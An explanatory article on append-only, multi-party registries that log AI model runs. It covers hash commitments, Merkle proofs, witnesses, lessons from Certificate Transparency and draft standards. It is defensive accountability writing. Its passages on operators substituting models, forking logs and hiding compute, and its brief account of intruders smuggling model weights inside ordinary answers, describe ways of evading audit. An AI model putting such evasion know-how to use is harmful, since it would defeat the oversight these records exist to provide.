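# Append-Only Distributed Registries of AI Inference

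## What is an inference registry, and what is it meant to show?

An inference registry is an append-only log of AI model runs, which means that new entries go at the end and old ones stay unchanged. Each run, or each batch of runs, has an entry. Several independent parties keep or check the log, so nobody can alter or remove an old entry without someone else noticing.

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. For a chatbot, the input is a prompt, the text a user types, and the output is the answer. Models differ mostly in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and inference uses unchanged. Many companies keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet. A customer sends a prompt, gets an answer, and has to trust the company about what produced it.

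### One prompt and the entry it leaves

A bank might run an assistant for mortgage customers. A customer asks, "Can I afford a £250,000 loan on £40,000 a year?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, on our five-year fixed rate." The bank has to record this exchange in a log that outsiders will hold, without showing them the customer's finances.

An inference registry relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a standard formula computes from any piece of data. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 256 bits whether the input is a single word or a terabyte of model weights. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and in practice no one can find two different inputs that share one. The bank can also hash its model's weights, architecture and settings together, and an entry can identify the model by that hash.

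A plain hash of a short answer can reveal the answer, though, because an outsider who suspects what the assistant said can hash the suspected sentence and compare. So the bank adds a long random number to the text before hashing it, and gives that number to the customer. The result is a commitment, a published value that fixes the text without revealing it. The customer can later show an auditor the text and the number, and the auditor can redo the hash and check that it matches. The bank cannot substitute a different answer, because it cannot find one that produces the same hash.

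Then the bank adds a digital signature. It signs the entry with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this entry. The finished entry might look like this, with invented and shortened values:

| Part of the entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 2 March 2026, 14:07:31 |
| Model fingerprint | 9f3c…e1 |
| Commitment to the prompt | 41b8…07 |
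| Commitment to the answer | c25d…9a |
| Bank's signature | 7e60…4f |

The customer keeps a signed copy as a receipt. If the loan goes wrong six months later and the customer complains that the assistant approved it, the bank cannot deny that the assistant gave that answer. The entry is much weaker evidence of which model was used, because the bank could have entered the fingerprint of its well-tested model while running a cheaper one.

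Four parties have a part in this, and each knows different things.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, which runs the model and makes the entries | Prompts, answers, weights and its own internal records | Usually nothing about its own runs |
| User | Their own prompt, answer and receipt | The weights, other users' text, and which model really ran |
| Log keeper, which stores the log and signs its state | Times, fingerprints, commitments and the number of entries | The text behind the commitments, and any run the operator left out |
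| Auditor, who checks entries against other evidence | The log, any receipts users hand over, and whatever the operator opens up | Everything the operator keeps closed |

The operator can also keep the log. Outside checks matter most in that case, so designs add a tree of hashes over the entries and have independent witnesses countersign it.

### Three uses for the record

A customer may want to know which model answered a prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users today cannot check this. A service that routes prompts might substitute another model to save money, or an attacker might alter the response in transit, and users cannot reliably detect either from the quality of the answer.

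Customers who buy through resellers already have reason to check which model produced an answer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to provide official models without the makers' regional restrictions. The audit tested three of them for usefulness, safety and model identity. Their behaviour often differed from that of the official services, and some endpoints showed signs of running a different model from the one advertised. If the model's maker kept a registry, a customer could look there for an entry matching the answer. A missing entry would suggest that the reseller got the answer elsewhere or changed it.

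*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes one way a provider can let customers check its service. The provider publishes a hash of its model when it launches the service. With each answer, it returns a commitment to the model's logits, the scores the model uses to pick each next piece of text. In an audit, the provider has to produce a cryptographic proof about those scores. The customer has to request the audit within a set period, after which the provider may delete the stored data.

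Investigators come to the record after something has gone wrong, and they need more than the model's name. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical bank whose assistant, BankGPT, recommends a mortgage. The bank's underwriters later tell the customer that the product does not suit their income and risk profile. To find out what happened, reviewers need to know:

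- which version of the model was serving customers at that moment
- which prompt templates and generation settings were active
- who approved the deployment, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix.

An inference registry could establish which model version ran and, if its entries cover them, which settings it used, but it would not contain the approvals. The paper's hospital scenario has the same gap. An assistant called NoteAssist drafts visit notes, and the safety office then notices delayed follow-up of abnormal test results. Reviewers want to know how often clinicians accepted a draft with hardly any edits. Clinicians make that decision after the inference is over, so a record of model runs alone would not show it.

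Regulators and treaty partners care less about any one answer than about what the chips were doing. If countries agreed to ban very large training runs but allow inference, a data centre could show that its chips were busy answering prompts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as compute accounting. Inspectors add up the declared and verified use of the chips and compare the total with the chips' full capacity to see whether enough is left over for a forbidden run. Registry entries would supply the figures for inference.

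The sum can go wrong even when the operator is honest. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. A third of the work is missing from the declaration, and an auditor can't tell from the totals alone whether that third was harmless repetition or a hidden job.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a different way to detect hidden jobs. The inspecting side stores hashes of the data centre's network traffic, and the operator keeps the readable data. The method is meant only to detect undeclared work and does not check whether declared work obeys the rules.

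Assessments differ on how soon such verification could be used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of computing power, and its split between training and inference, among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon. The board expects sophisticated checks built into chips to take a few years, and suggests starting with cryptographic audit trails or self-reporting. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reviews the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* and concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, and that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

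These uses require different registries. The customer needs only one accurate entry. The treaty inspector needs every entry, since a single omitted job might be the one that matters, but may never need to read a prompt. The investigator needs the text and settings to be kept until someone complains, which takes months in the bank's case.

### Records that are easy to confuse with it

A list of approved models has one line per model, and it does not change when somebody uses one. The list alone does not show whether anyone followed it, but an auditor can check the model in every registry entry against it.

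Logs of software versions are closer to an inference registry. Some AI services run models inside hardware that isolates the computation from the machine's owner and signs a certificate identifying the code that is running. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how public logs of those certificates and of code changes let an auditor check later what ran on a given day. Apple and Meta also have public logs of this kind.

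An attack on NEAR AI, one of these services, illustrates what such records can show. A company called teemoon had been reviewing NEAR AI's software images since July 2026. In August, teemoon noted that certain control routes in the model-serving software needed no password. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker reached one of those routes through a second flaw, which teemoon had missed, and ran malicious code. A software log can help establish that the vulnerable version was running on those dates. The log doesn't record prompts, so it cannot show which answers the machine produced during the attack.

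An ordinary server log records individual requests, often in more detail than a registry entry would. But the company controls the log and can edit or delete it, and outsiders see only what the company gives them. The evidence may also be scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files, deployment logs and email threads, as Ojewale and colleagues describe. A company could still use its server log as raw material for a registry by publishing a commitment to each line as it writes that line.

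### Where the idea came from, and what exists

Cryptographers designed logs that expose tampering before anyone applied them to AI. Their first big public use was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the web certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real site. The system began more than a decade ago, according to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*. Developers then adopted the method for software packages and firmware, and more recently for AI models.

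In each of these logs, somebody can recognise a bad entry. The owner of a website knows whether they asked for a certificate. For one firmware log, anyone can rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes. Bad entries are harder to recognise for inference, because the customer knows their own prompt and answer but doesn't have the same knowledge of the model.

The term "inference registry" appears in *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft defines an inference registry as an append-only, ordered log of entries, divided by session. Each entry ties an output of an AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, to evidence of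 the computation behind it. The draft is less strict about who keeps the log, which a company's identity-management platform may host. It recommends copies in several data-centre zones, but these protect more against loss than against a dishonest keeper.

The draft has no official standing as a standard. It is an individual draft by four people who work at JPMorgan Chase, Oracle, Telefonica and Aryaka, and the IETF working group's page, *Secure Patterns for Internet CrEdentials (spice)*, lists it under related documents rather than the group's own. Internet-Drafts last at most six months, and Krishnan and colleagues set this one to expire on 19 September 2026. The IETF's author page for Ramki Krishnan still listed it as active in July, and it was still at its first version, 00, in late August. It is unconfirmed whether they renewed it after the expiry date.

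Some people have built on the draft anyway. *AFiR SPICE Profile* (Rotzin, 2026) presents a system for multi-agent pipelines as the first production implementation of the draft's central field, with all its parts handling live traffic by June 2026. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, August 2026) describes an open standard for hardware-signed evidence of what AI agents run.

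Proofs of the model have advanced faster than the draft allowed for. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. In March, Krishnan and colleagues put the practical limit for these proofs at models of about 100 million parameters (roughly, weights). In November, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype tested on a model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times ordinary serving per graphics chip, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

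The pieces of an inference registry exist, but some are much closer to ready than others. No large AI company appears to use them together to record all its inference in a registry that outsiders check.

An auditor of an inference registry has to check whether the record was changed, whether each entry is true, and whether anything is missing. Software can help with the first check by confirming that an entry is in the log, that the log has only grown, and that all readers see the same version. As transparency.dev explains, these checks test the log keeper, and somebody still has to examine the entries because "Lies can also be recorded in logs." Reading the entries won't reveal a run that the operator never entered.

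## How does a log kept by many parties stop its keeper from rewriting it?

Suppose the bank in the mortgage example keeps its own log, and six months later it wants to remove the entry in which its assistant approved the loan. A hash chain makes this harder. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it. If the bank edits entry 500, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 501. The bank can correct the copy, but that changes the hash of entry 501, so the bank has to correct every later entry as well. Anyone who noted the newest hash, known as the head, before the edit will find that it has changed.

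*PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) describes a chain like this for AI systems on robots and other small devices, which may have no network connection and can't spare the power to sign every record. Each record has a header of at least 156 bytes, with a sequence number, the hash of the previous header and the hash of the record's contents. An auditor can check the chain by computing one hash per record, without any keys or reading the contents. The chain will still pass this check if the operator destroys the key to some encrypted contents.

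Someone who deletes ten records and relinks the rest leaves a gap in the sequence numbers. But they could also renumber the later records, which takes only some computing time because the records aren't signed. The auditor therefore needs an earlier copy of the chain's head, stored where the operator can't reach it. Sparysh and Verteletskyi also point out that an operator could run a whole session before writing a tidy chain about it.

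Hash chains are also slow to check. To show a customer that entry 500 belongs to a chain of a billion entries, the keeper has to send nearly all of the billion headers, which is about 156 gigabytes at 156 bytes each.

### A Merkle tree over eight entries

A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in a 1979 thesis, cuts this to under a kilobyte. The keeper hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. This last hash, called the root, depends on every entry.

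For eight inference entries, d0 to d7, the tree looks like this:

```
                     root
               /              \
          N0123                N4567
         /     \              /     \
      N01       N23        N45       N67
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    L0   L1   L2   L3    L4   L5   L6   L7
```

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give one formula for the leaves at the bottom and another for the nodes above them:

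- leaf = HASH(0x00 || entry)
- node = HASH(0x01 || left child || right child)

The sign || means that one piece of data follows directly after another. The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish the two kinds of hash. Without them, a dishonest keeper could join L4 and L5 and present the result as an entry whose leaf hash equals N45.

Say d5 is the mortgage answer. The customer has the entry, and the keeper has published a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's size and root at one moment. The keeper now sends an inclusion proof, which for d5 is the list [L4, N67, N0123]. The customer's software works upwards:

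1. L5 = HASH(0x00 || d5)
2. N45 = HASH(0x01 || L4 || L5)
3. N4567 = HASH(0x01 || N45 || N67)
4. root = HASH(0x01 || N0123 || N4567)

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, d5 is in the log. The keeper could fake the proof for a missing entry only by finding two different inputs with the same hash.

The proof has one hash for each level below the root, so its length grows with log2 N, where N is the number of entries. Eight entries need 3 hashes, a million need 20, and a billion need 30. With SHA-256 each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof for a log of a billion entries is 960 bytes.

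A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries and now sees one for eight. The rule is to split a list at the largest power of two below its size, so the first six entries divide into four on the left and two on the right. The old root is therefore HASH(0x01 || N0123 || N45).

The keeper sends [N45, N67, N0123]. The auditor computes the old root from N0123 and N45 and compares it with the saved checkpoint. Then the auditor combines N45 with N67, combines the result with N0123, and compares that with the new root. If the bank had altered d2 in the meantime, N0123 would have changed, and no single value of it would produce both roots. A consistency proof for N entries needs at most log2 N hashes, rounded up, plus one, or 31 for a billion entries.

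User software can run both checks automatically. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes a routine in which the software stores the size and root of the last log it saw. Before accepting an entry from a longer log, the software requests a consistency proof from the old root to the new one, then an inclusion proof for the entry.

### Two versions of a perfect log

Both proofs are about one particular root. They can't show that everybody else has the same root.

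The bank could create a split view by keeping two trees. In the tree it shows customers, d5 is the mortgage answer, and the customer's inclusion proof works. In the tree it shows the auditor, d5 is a harmless question about opening hours, and the auditor's consistency proofs work every day because the bank adds to both trees correctly from then on. In a rollback, the bank shows the auditor an old checkpoint from before the mortgage answer and presents it as the latest. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, note that a log operator can do either even with a Merkle tree. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge in the standard itself that split views are possible, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until some other mechanism addresses the problem.

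Split views are still risky for the keeper. The customer's software only accepts logs that extend the one it has already seen, so the bank has to maintain both versions forever. The bank has also signed both, and two signed checkpoints with the same size but different roots are proof of cheating that anyone can verify. The bank's only excuse would be that someone stole its key.

A split view has also happened by accident. Izenpe, a Spanish company that issued web certificates and ran a log of them, also used the log's signing key for testing, and so published two conflicting versions of the log under one key. Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* dates the discovery to May 2016. Izenpe lost its status as a log operator.

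### Ways to make everyone see the same log

The easiest remedy is for readers to compare checkpoints. If the customer and the auditor hold checkpoints of the same size, the roots must match. If the sizes differ, they can demand a consistency proof between the two. But a mortgage customer and a bank inspector have little reason to contact each other, and the comparison may come months after the harm.

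Independent parties called witnesses compare checkpoints before users accept them. The keeper sends each witness every new checkpoint, along with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that the witness signed. If the proof holds, the witness countersigns. User software rejects any checkpoint without enough countersignatures. A witness does little work, because it has to store only the latest checkpoint for each log and never looks at the entries. In an inference registry, it would see the size and root of the bank's log but nothing about the customers. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added witnesses to a small public directory of encryption keys and found that they delayed each new checkpoint by less than a second. The countersignatures in this system also include the time, so a reader can spot a stale checkpoint.

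The number of countersignatures needed depends on how much the groups of signers overlap. Valsorda's directory requires two out of three. Any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member, and an honest witness will not sign two conflicting versions. If the shared witness is dishonest, the keeper can show one version to the second witness and the other to the third, and collect two signatures for each. In Valsorda's demonstration, one of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, which also runs the directory, so Geomys could in principle do this. A bank that copied the set-up would need to leave itself out of the witness list or require more signatures.

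Requiring signatures from three of four witnesses would be safer. Any two groups of three share at least two witnesses, so one dishonest witness isn't enough to get two versions of the log signed. The number of signatures required by monitors, the programs that read the whole log, also matters. If users need signatures from only three of ten witnesses, Valsorda advises giving monitors signatures from at least eight. Three plus eight is more than ten, so the two groups must share a witness.

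There are still few independent witnesses. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 purpose-built witness devices held by trusted custodians, but a single Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. Transparency.dev also lists witnesses that the team runs itself for development, and warns that nobody should rely on them. Valsorda's directory uses one of these development witnesses.

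Ledgers that run a consensus protocol go further, because several organisations decide together what goes into the log. Each keeps a full copy, and an entry counts only once enough of them have signed it. Withstanding f dishonest nodes usually takes 3f + 1 nodes in total. Up to f nodes may stop answering, so 2f + 1 signatures must be enough to continue. Any two groups of 2f + 1 nodes share at least f + 1 members, at least one of which is honest. For f = 1, this gives four nodes and three signatures, as for the witnesses. The bank, its regulator, an audit firm and a consumer group might each run a node. Every node has to receive and vote on every entry, so the ledger becomes slower and more expensive as members join.

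Public blockchains let anyone take part, and rely on no attacker controlling most of the computing power, or too large a share of the staked money, behind the chain. Bitcoin aims for one new block every ten minutes and each transaction costs a fee, so nobody would put every AI answer on such a chain. An operator would instead post the root of its own log periodically, and readers could then check that it had posted only one root for each moment. They would still have to agree on which account to watch, since an operator could post different histories from different accounts.

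The last approach runs the log on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the same isolating hardware that some AI services use for their models. The bank can own the machines, but it can't alter the log software running on them, and that software won't let anyone fork the log or roll it back. According to Shiina and colleagues, the Confidential Consortium Framework and Nimble both work this way and keep several copies so that the log survives a crash. Readers have to trust the chip maker and whoever reviewed the software. The guarantee covers only a single log, so Shiina and colleagues tie the AI service to the log that its users inspect. In their tests, writing to such a ledger before an AI agent sent out any user data made tasks take 0.44% longer.

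| Arrangement | Who must be honest | Delay | Throughput and cost | What "distributed" adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers compare checkpoints | The readers who compare | None for the entry; discovery may take months | Almost free at any volume | Independent checking |
| Witnesses | Enough that any two signing groups share an honest member | Under a second per checkpoint | One small check per checkpoint, however many entries it covers | Independent checking |
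| Consensus ledger | More than two thirds of the nodes | Several rounds of messages | Falls in speed and rises in cost with each node | Copies, and shared authority to write |
| Public blockchain | Holders of most of the computing power, or of enough of the stake | Minutes or more on Bitcoin | A fee per transaction, so suitable for roots only | Copies, and shared authority over the order of roots |
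| Ledger inside TEEs | The chip maker and the software's reviewers | Small | Several special machines | Copies, mainly against crashes |

Sharing the authority to write adds less to an inference registry than it seems to. The regulator's node can vote on whether the bank's entry comes next, but it can't check whether the entry names the right model. It can stop the bank from changing the entry later, but witnesses do that with much less overhead. Copies are easy to add to any of these designs because old entries never change. Voting nodes make more sense when outsiders also need to write, for instance if customers could register their own receipts and the bank might want to keep them out.

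An operator can also keep a fast, private log locally and send only checkpoints to outside witnesses, as Mih (2026) proposes in an Internet-Draft. Sparysh and Verteletskyi allow something similar for their hash chain when the device has a connection.

### Certificate Transparency

The longest-running test of these ideas is Certificate Transparency. Browsers trust companies called certificate authorities to issue web certificates. In 2011 an attacker broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and created false certificates for hundreds of websites, including Google and Skype. Someone used the certificates to eavesdrop on email and web browsing in Iran for almost two months, according to an investigation that ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* cites. DigiNotar did not immediately tell its customers or the authorities about the break-in and later went bankrupt.

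A public log would have exposed the false certificates to the sites' owners. Google launched the first such log in 2013. Chrome began requiring logging for one premium type of certificate in 2015, and for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple followed that October. In 2017 the logs helped show that Symantec, one of the authorities, had wrongly issued thousands of certificates, and all the major platforms eventually stopped trusting it.

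When an authority submits a certificate, the log keeper returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include the certificate. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two different logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer, and at least two of the logs must have different operators. If the timestamps are missing, the visitor sees a full-page warning instead of the site. According to Google Chrome, an authority could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking Chrome's rules, but the certificate would be of little use. That policy seems to have tightened, as Encryption Consulting reports that Chrome has required authorities to log every web certificate since 15 June 2026.

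Outside readers can detect some log failures by recomputing the root from the entries. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, a monitoring program called Cert Spotter raised an alert about a log named Yeti 2022. It had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root that did not match the one the keeper had signed. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021), who runs Cert Spotter, traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066 and found that flipping a single bit of that entry's hash produced the hash in the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed that bit before the keeper signed the root.

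Nobody could repair the log, because the keeper had already signed the wrong root and no computer could find a certificate to fit the damaged hash. Google's monitoring had also caught the fault, and O'Brien (2021) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that Chrome would retire the log on 21 July. No websites broke, because their certificates also had timestamps from other logs. An inference registry could have the same kind of monitors, since they can recompute the root from commitments without seeing any prompts. A customer whose only receipt came from a failed log would be worse off than those websites, which is a good reason to register entries in two logs.

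Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. In four cases the keeper had signed roots that contradicted each other. In six others the keeper had signed timestamps promising to add certificates to the tree but never added them. Chrome could not detect this from the timestamp because it checks the timestamp's signature but doesn't request an inclusion proof. Ayer advises log keepers to issue a timestamp only after signing and storing a new root. An inference registry could follow this advice from the start by putting an inclusion proof in every receipt.

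Certificate logging on the web is moving the same way. The newer type of log that Chrome accepts must add entries within a minute, according to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a large free certificate authority, planned to shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026. The IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) builds the logging into the certificate itself. One motive is that signatures that resist quantum computers are much larger than today's. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes the strain this puts on connections that need logged certificates.

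Running a log takes modest computing resources even at this scale. Valsorda (2026) reports in *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* that a production certificate log needs two processor cores, 300 MB of memory and about 250 megabits per second of bandwidth.

### SCITT, the general form

The IETF has since published a general version of the design, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), as the standards document RFC 9943. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it with software in mind, but the log doesn't need to understand what it stores, so the same steps work for an AI answer:

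1. The issuer, here the bank, writes a statement about the answer and signs it. If the text is too sensitive to send, the bank signs a hash of it.
2. The bank submits the signed statement to a transparency service, SCITT's name for a log keeper.
3. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts. The policy is itself an entry in the log, so auditors can see which rules applied at the time.
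4. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
5. The bank attaches the receipt to the statement and passes both to the customer, who can verify them offline.

The standard's sample receipt comes from a log of eight entries and contains three hashes, as does the proof for d5. The bank can register one statement with several services and attach all the receipts.

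SCITT leaves some of the hardest design choices to whoever builds the log. It requires that everyone with access see the same sequence of statements, but doesn't specify how to achieve this; consensus and TEEs are two options. It also allows a service whose signing key has been stolen to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. This may be sensible for software releases, but in an inference registry it would give a keeper a plausible excuse for removing a week of entries. Witnesses should therefore keep the old checkpoints, and auditors should ask to see the discarded entries.

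Issuers can also register some statements and hold back others. To counter this, Birkholz and colleagues say recipients should not accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust.

### What would refuse an unlogged AI answer?

Browsers apply that remedy to certificates, and it worked there for reasons that are partly specific to the web. The browser comes from a different company than the website or the certificate authority. A few companies make the browsers that nearly everyone uses, and the browser checks the certificate before the page loads, with no effort from the user. A site with an unlogged certificate loses its visitors, so authorities have a strong reason to log. Even so, browser makers took five years after the first log to require logging generally, because requiring it earlier would have broken many websites.

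The download tool for the programming language Go is a similar gatekeeper. Valsorda describes how it checks an inclusion proof for every package it fetches, without package authors having to do anything.

A chatbot has no obvious counterpart. The app that displays the answer usually comes from the company that runs the model, so the company would be policing itself. The answer also appears word by word, and the operator can't log the complete text until the model finishes. An app could show the answer at once and add a warning if no receipt arrived within a second or two, but by then the user has read it. Refusing an answer is also a loss to the customer each time, whereas a refused certificate is easily replaced with a logged one that will serve for months.

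The idea works better where software receives the answer and an organisation other than the AI company controls that software. A bank that buys its model from an AI company could set its own gateway to block any response without a receipt. A payment service could decline an instruction from an AI agent unless it came with receipts from two logs under different operators, as Chrome does with certificates. These recipients can wait a second, and they bear some of the loss if the answer is wrong. They would also need a rule for outages. Chrome stops enforcing the requirement if it hasn't been able to update its list of logs for 70 days, which is tolerable for a browser but would expose a payment system to fraud.

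Large buyers could probably impose such a rule on their suppliers without waiting for the whole industry. But the rule would cover only answers that someone outside the operator receives. When a company runs a model for its own purposes and keeps the output, there is no outside recipient to reject it.

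## What would each entry contain, and how large would the registry grow?

A payment service that rejects instructions without a receipt must also decide what the entry behind the receipt has to contain. The bank's mortgage entry had only five parts. The inference-chain draft by Krishnan and colleagues requires nine fields, and its examples add a hash of the input and the evidence about the computation.

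| Field | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Entry type | Whether the evidence is a hardware attestation, a zero-knowledge proof or both |
| Agent identity | Which AI agent ran the model |
| Model fingerprint | Which weights the operator claims to have used |
| Model name | The name and version people use, such as "analyst-model-v3.2" |
| Input hash (in the examples only) | Whether a prompt that someone produces later matches the one the operator recorded |
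| Output hash | Whether an answer that someone produces later matches the one the operator recorded |
| Link to the intent chain | Where to find the matching entry in a second log, which records what each agent received and produced |
| Timestamp | When the evidence was ready |
| Proof or attestation | Whether anything besides the operator's word supports the fingerprint |
| Digest and signature | Who vouches for the entry, and whether anyone has changed it since |

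The draft defines the model fingerprint in three ways. The glossary defines it as a hash of the weights, the architecture and the inference settings. The list of fields leaves out the settings, and the statement that a zero-knowledge proof must establish covers only the weights. Suppose the bank raises its assistant's temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. The fingerprint would change under the glossary's definition but not under the other two. A registry would have to choose one definition, or an auditor who saw a new fingerprint wouldn't know whether the bank had changed its model or only a setting.

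Entries also don't have to include a hash of the input. Without one, the bank's entry would fix the answer "Yes, on our five-year fixed rate" but not the question, so the bank could later pair that answer with a different question. A hardware attestation would prevent this, because it has to include a combined hash of the input and the output.

The timestamp records when the evidence was ready, which may be long after the model ran, because the draft lets an operator append a zero-knowledge proof minutes or hours later. An investigator who wants to know which model was live at 14:07 needs both the time the model ran and the time the evidence was ready.

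Under a companion IETF draft on the intent chain (2026), the operator's software writes each entry in a standard form, with its parts in a fixed order, so that the same entry always gives the same hash. It computes the digest by hashing everything except the digest and signature fields, then signs the result. The hashes of the entries become the leaves of a Merkle tree. This tree lacks the marker bytes that Certificate Transparency uses to distinguish leaves from nodes, so an auditor should also check that each entry is readable text and not two hashes joined together.

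### Why only the root travels with the access token

To make a payment, an AI agent sends the payment service an access token, a signed pass that states whom the agent acts for and what it may do. The agent sends the token with every request, so it has to be small. Krishnan and colleagues give the size of a hardware attestation as 2 to 4 kilobytes, and that of a STARK, one kind of zero-knowledge proof, as about 50 kilobytes. Ten attestations could add as much as 40 kilobytes to every request. The token needs to contain only the registry's address and the root of the tree, which is 32 bytes however many entries the session has.

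The payment service couldn't do much with the full entries anyway. It receives the token but not the prompts and answers, so it has nothing to compare with the hashes, and checking every signature would slow the request down. Under the IETF companion draft, the service normally confirms that the token's signature is valid and that a root is present, and leaves the rest to investigators. For financial decisions, Krishnan and colleagues also want it to check the hardware attestation, which it has to fetch from the registry.

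The registry must never store tokens, so that anyone who breaks into it can't steal usable ones. An investigator therefore needs both the token, which contains the signed root, and the registry, which contains the entries. If nobody kept the token, the operator could alter an entry and rebuild the tree, and there would be no signed root to check it against. The companion draft recommends archiving tokens, usually at the services that receive them. Each archived token then works like a checkpoint held by an outsider.

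This protection has a gap for late proofs. The server that issues tokens recomputes the root only when the agent exchanges its token for a new one, so no token covers a proof that arrives after the last exchange in a session.

### What other designs record

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose the Open Inference Market, in which owners of idle graphics cards answer prompts for pay. A gateway matches customers with these workers, and the record of each job has two parts. Before the work starts, the gateway signs a "job envelope" with:

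- the hash of the model's weights
- the versions of the serving software and of the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads
- the generation settings
- a commitment to the input
- the price, deadline and usage limit
- the future public random number that will decide whether an auditor checks the job.

Afterwards the worker and the gateway both sign a receipt with the output hash, the usage and the amount due. The gateway can't change the terms without being noticed, because the customer and the worker each hold a copy of the envelope. Every accepted job has to end in a receipt or an abort record, so an envelope with neither would show that a record is missing.

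A live network called BeeNet already issues receipts that both sides sign and that contain only hashes, according to its operator's documentation. Lin and Zhang sent it 32 requests, and every response carried the same label for a cluster of RTX 4090 cards. The label gives the type of card that did the work but doesn't identify the individual card.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that lets outsiders challenge an answer and have other machines recompute it, so the service fixes everything that could affect the result. The request specifies the model, the software package, the chip type, the driver version, the rule for choosing words and the random seed. It can also include a Merkle root over any documents or tool results that the prompt refers to. The receipt then needs only hashes of the request and the output, some identifiers, a pointer to the stored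 data and the operator's signature. The paper is inconsistent about whether the receipt includes the time, which appears in the operator's algorithm but not in the list of receipt fields.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, that an intruder on a company's servers could smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. An appendix sketches two Merkle trees, an "inference ledger" with a leaf for each inference and a "model ledger" with a leaf for each saved version of a model. When the server loads a model, an input or an output, it hashes the data and checks that the hash is in the right ledger. A trusted logging device signs the hashes with a key that no other machine has. Other systems keep copies of the hashes they come across and later check that the ledgers still contain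 them, so an intruder would have to break into many systems at once to rewrite the record.

| Item | Krishnan and colleagues | Lin and Zhang | Alves and colleagues | Rinberg and colleagues | What an auditor can't check without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fingerprint and name | Hash of weights | Identifier | Leaf in the model ledger | Which model the operator claims to have run |
| System prompt | No separate field | No separate field | No separate field | No separate field | Whether the operator's own instructions changed |
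| Sampling seed | None | Not listed apart from the settings | Yes | Needed for checking, but no field defined | Whether the model's random choices led to this answer |
| Batch size | None | None | None, as the software removes its effect | None | Whether a small mismatch in a rerun is innocent |
| Tool calls | None | None | Optional commitment to tool results | None | What the model read from outside, and what it did there |
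| Chip | Device certificate, in hardware attestations only | Hardware class | Chip type | None | Whether the operator credited one chip with two jobs at once |
| Amount of work | None | Usage | None | None | How much of the chips' capacity the run took |

The system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator places before the user's text. A bank might add "recommend our own products first" to its system prompt. If the input hash covers only the customer's question, the registry won't show this change. But if the hash also covers the system prompt, the customer can't recompute it without knowing the prompt. Separate commitments to the question and the system prompt would solve this and add 32 bytes to each entry.

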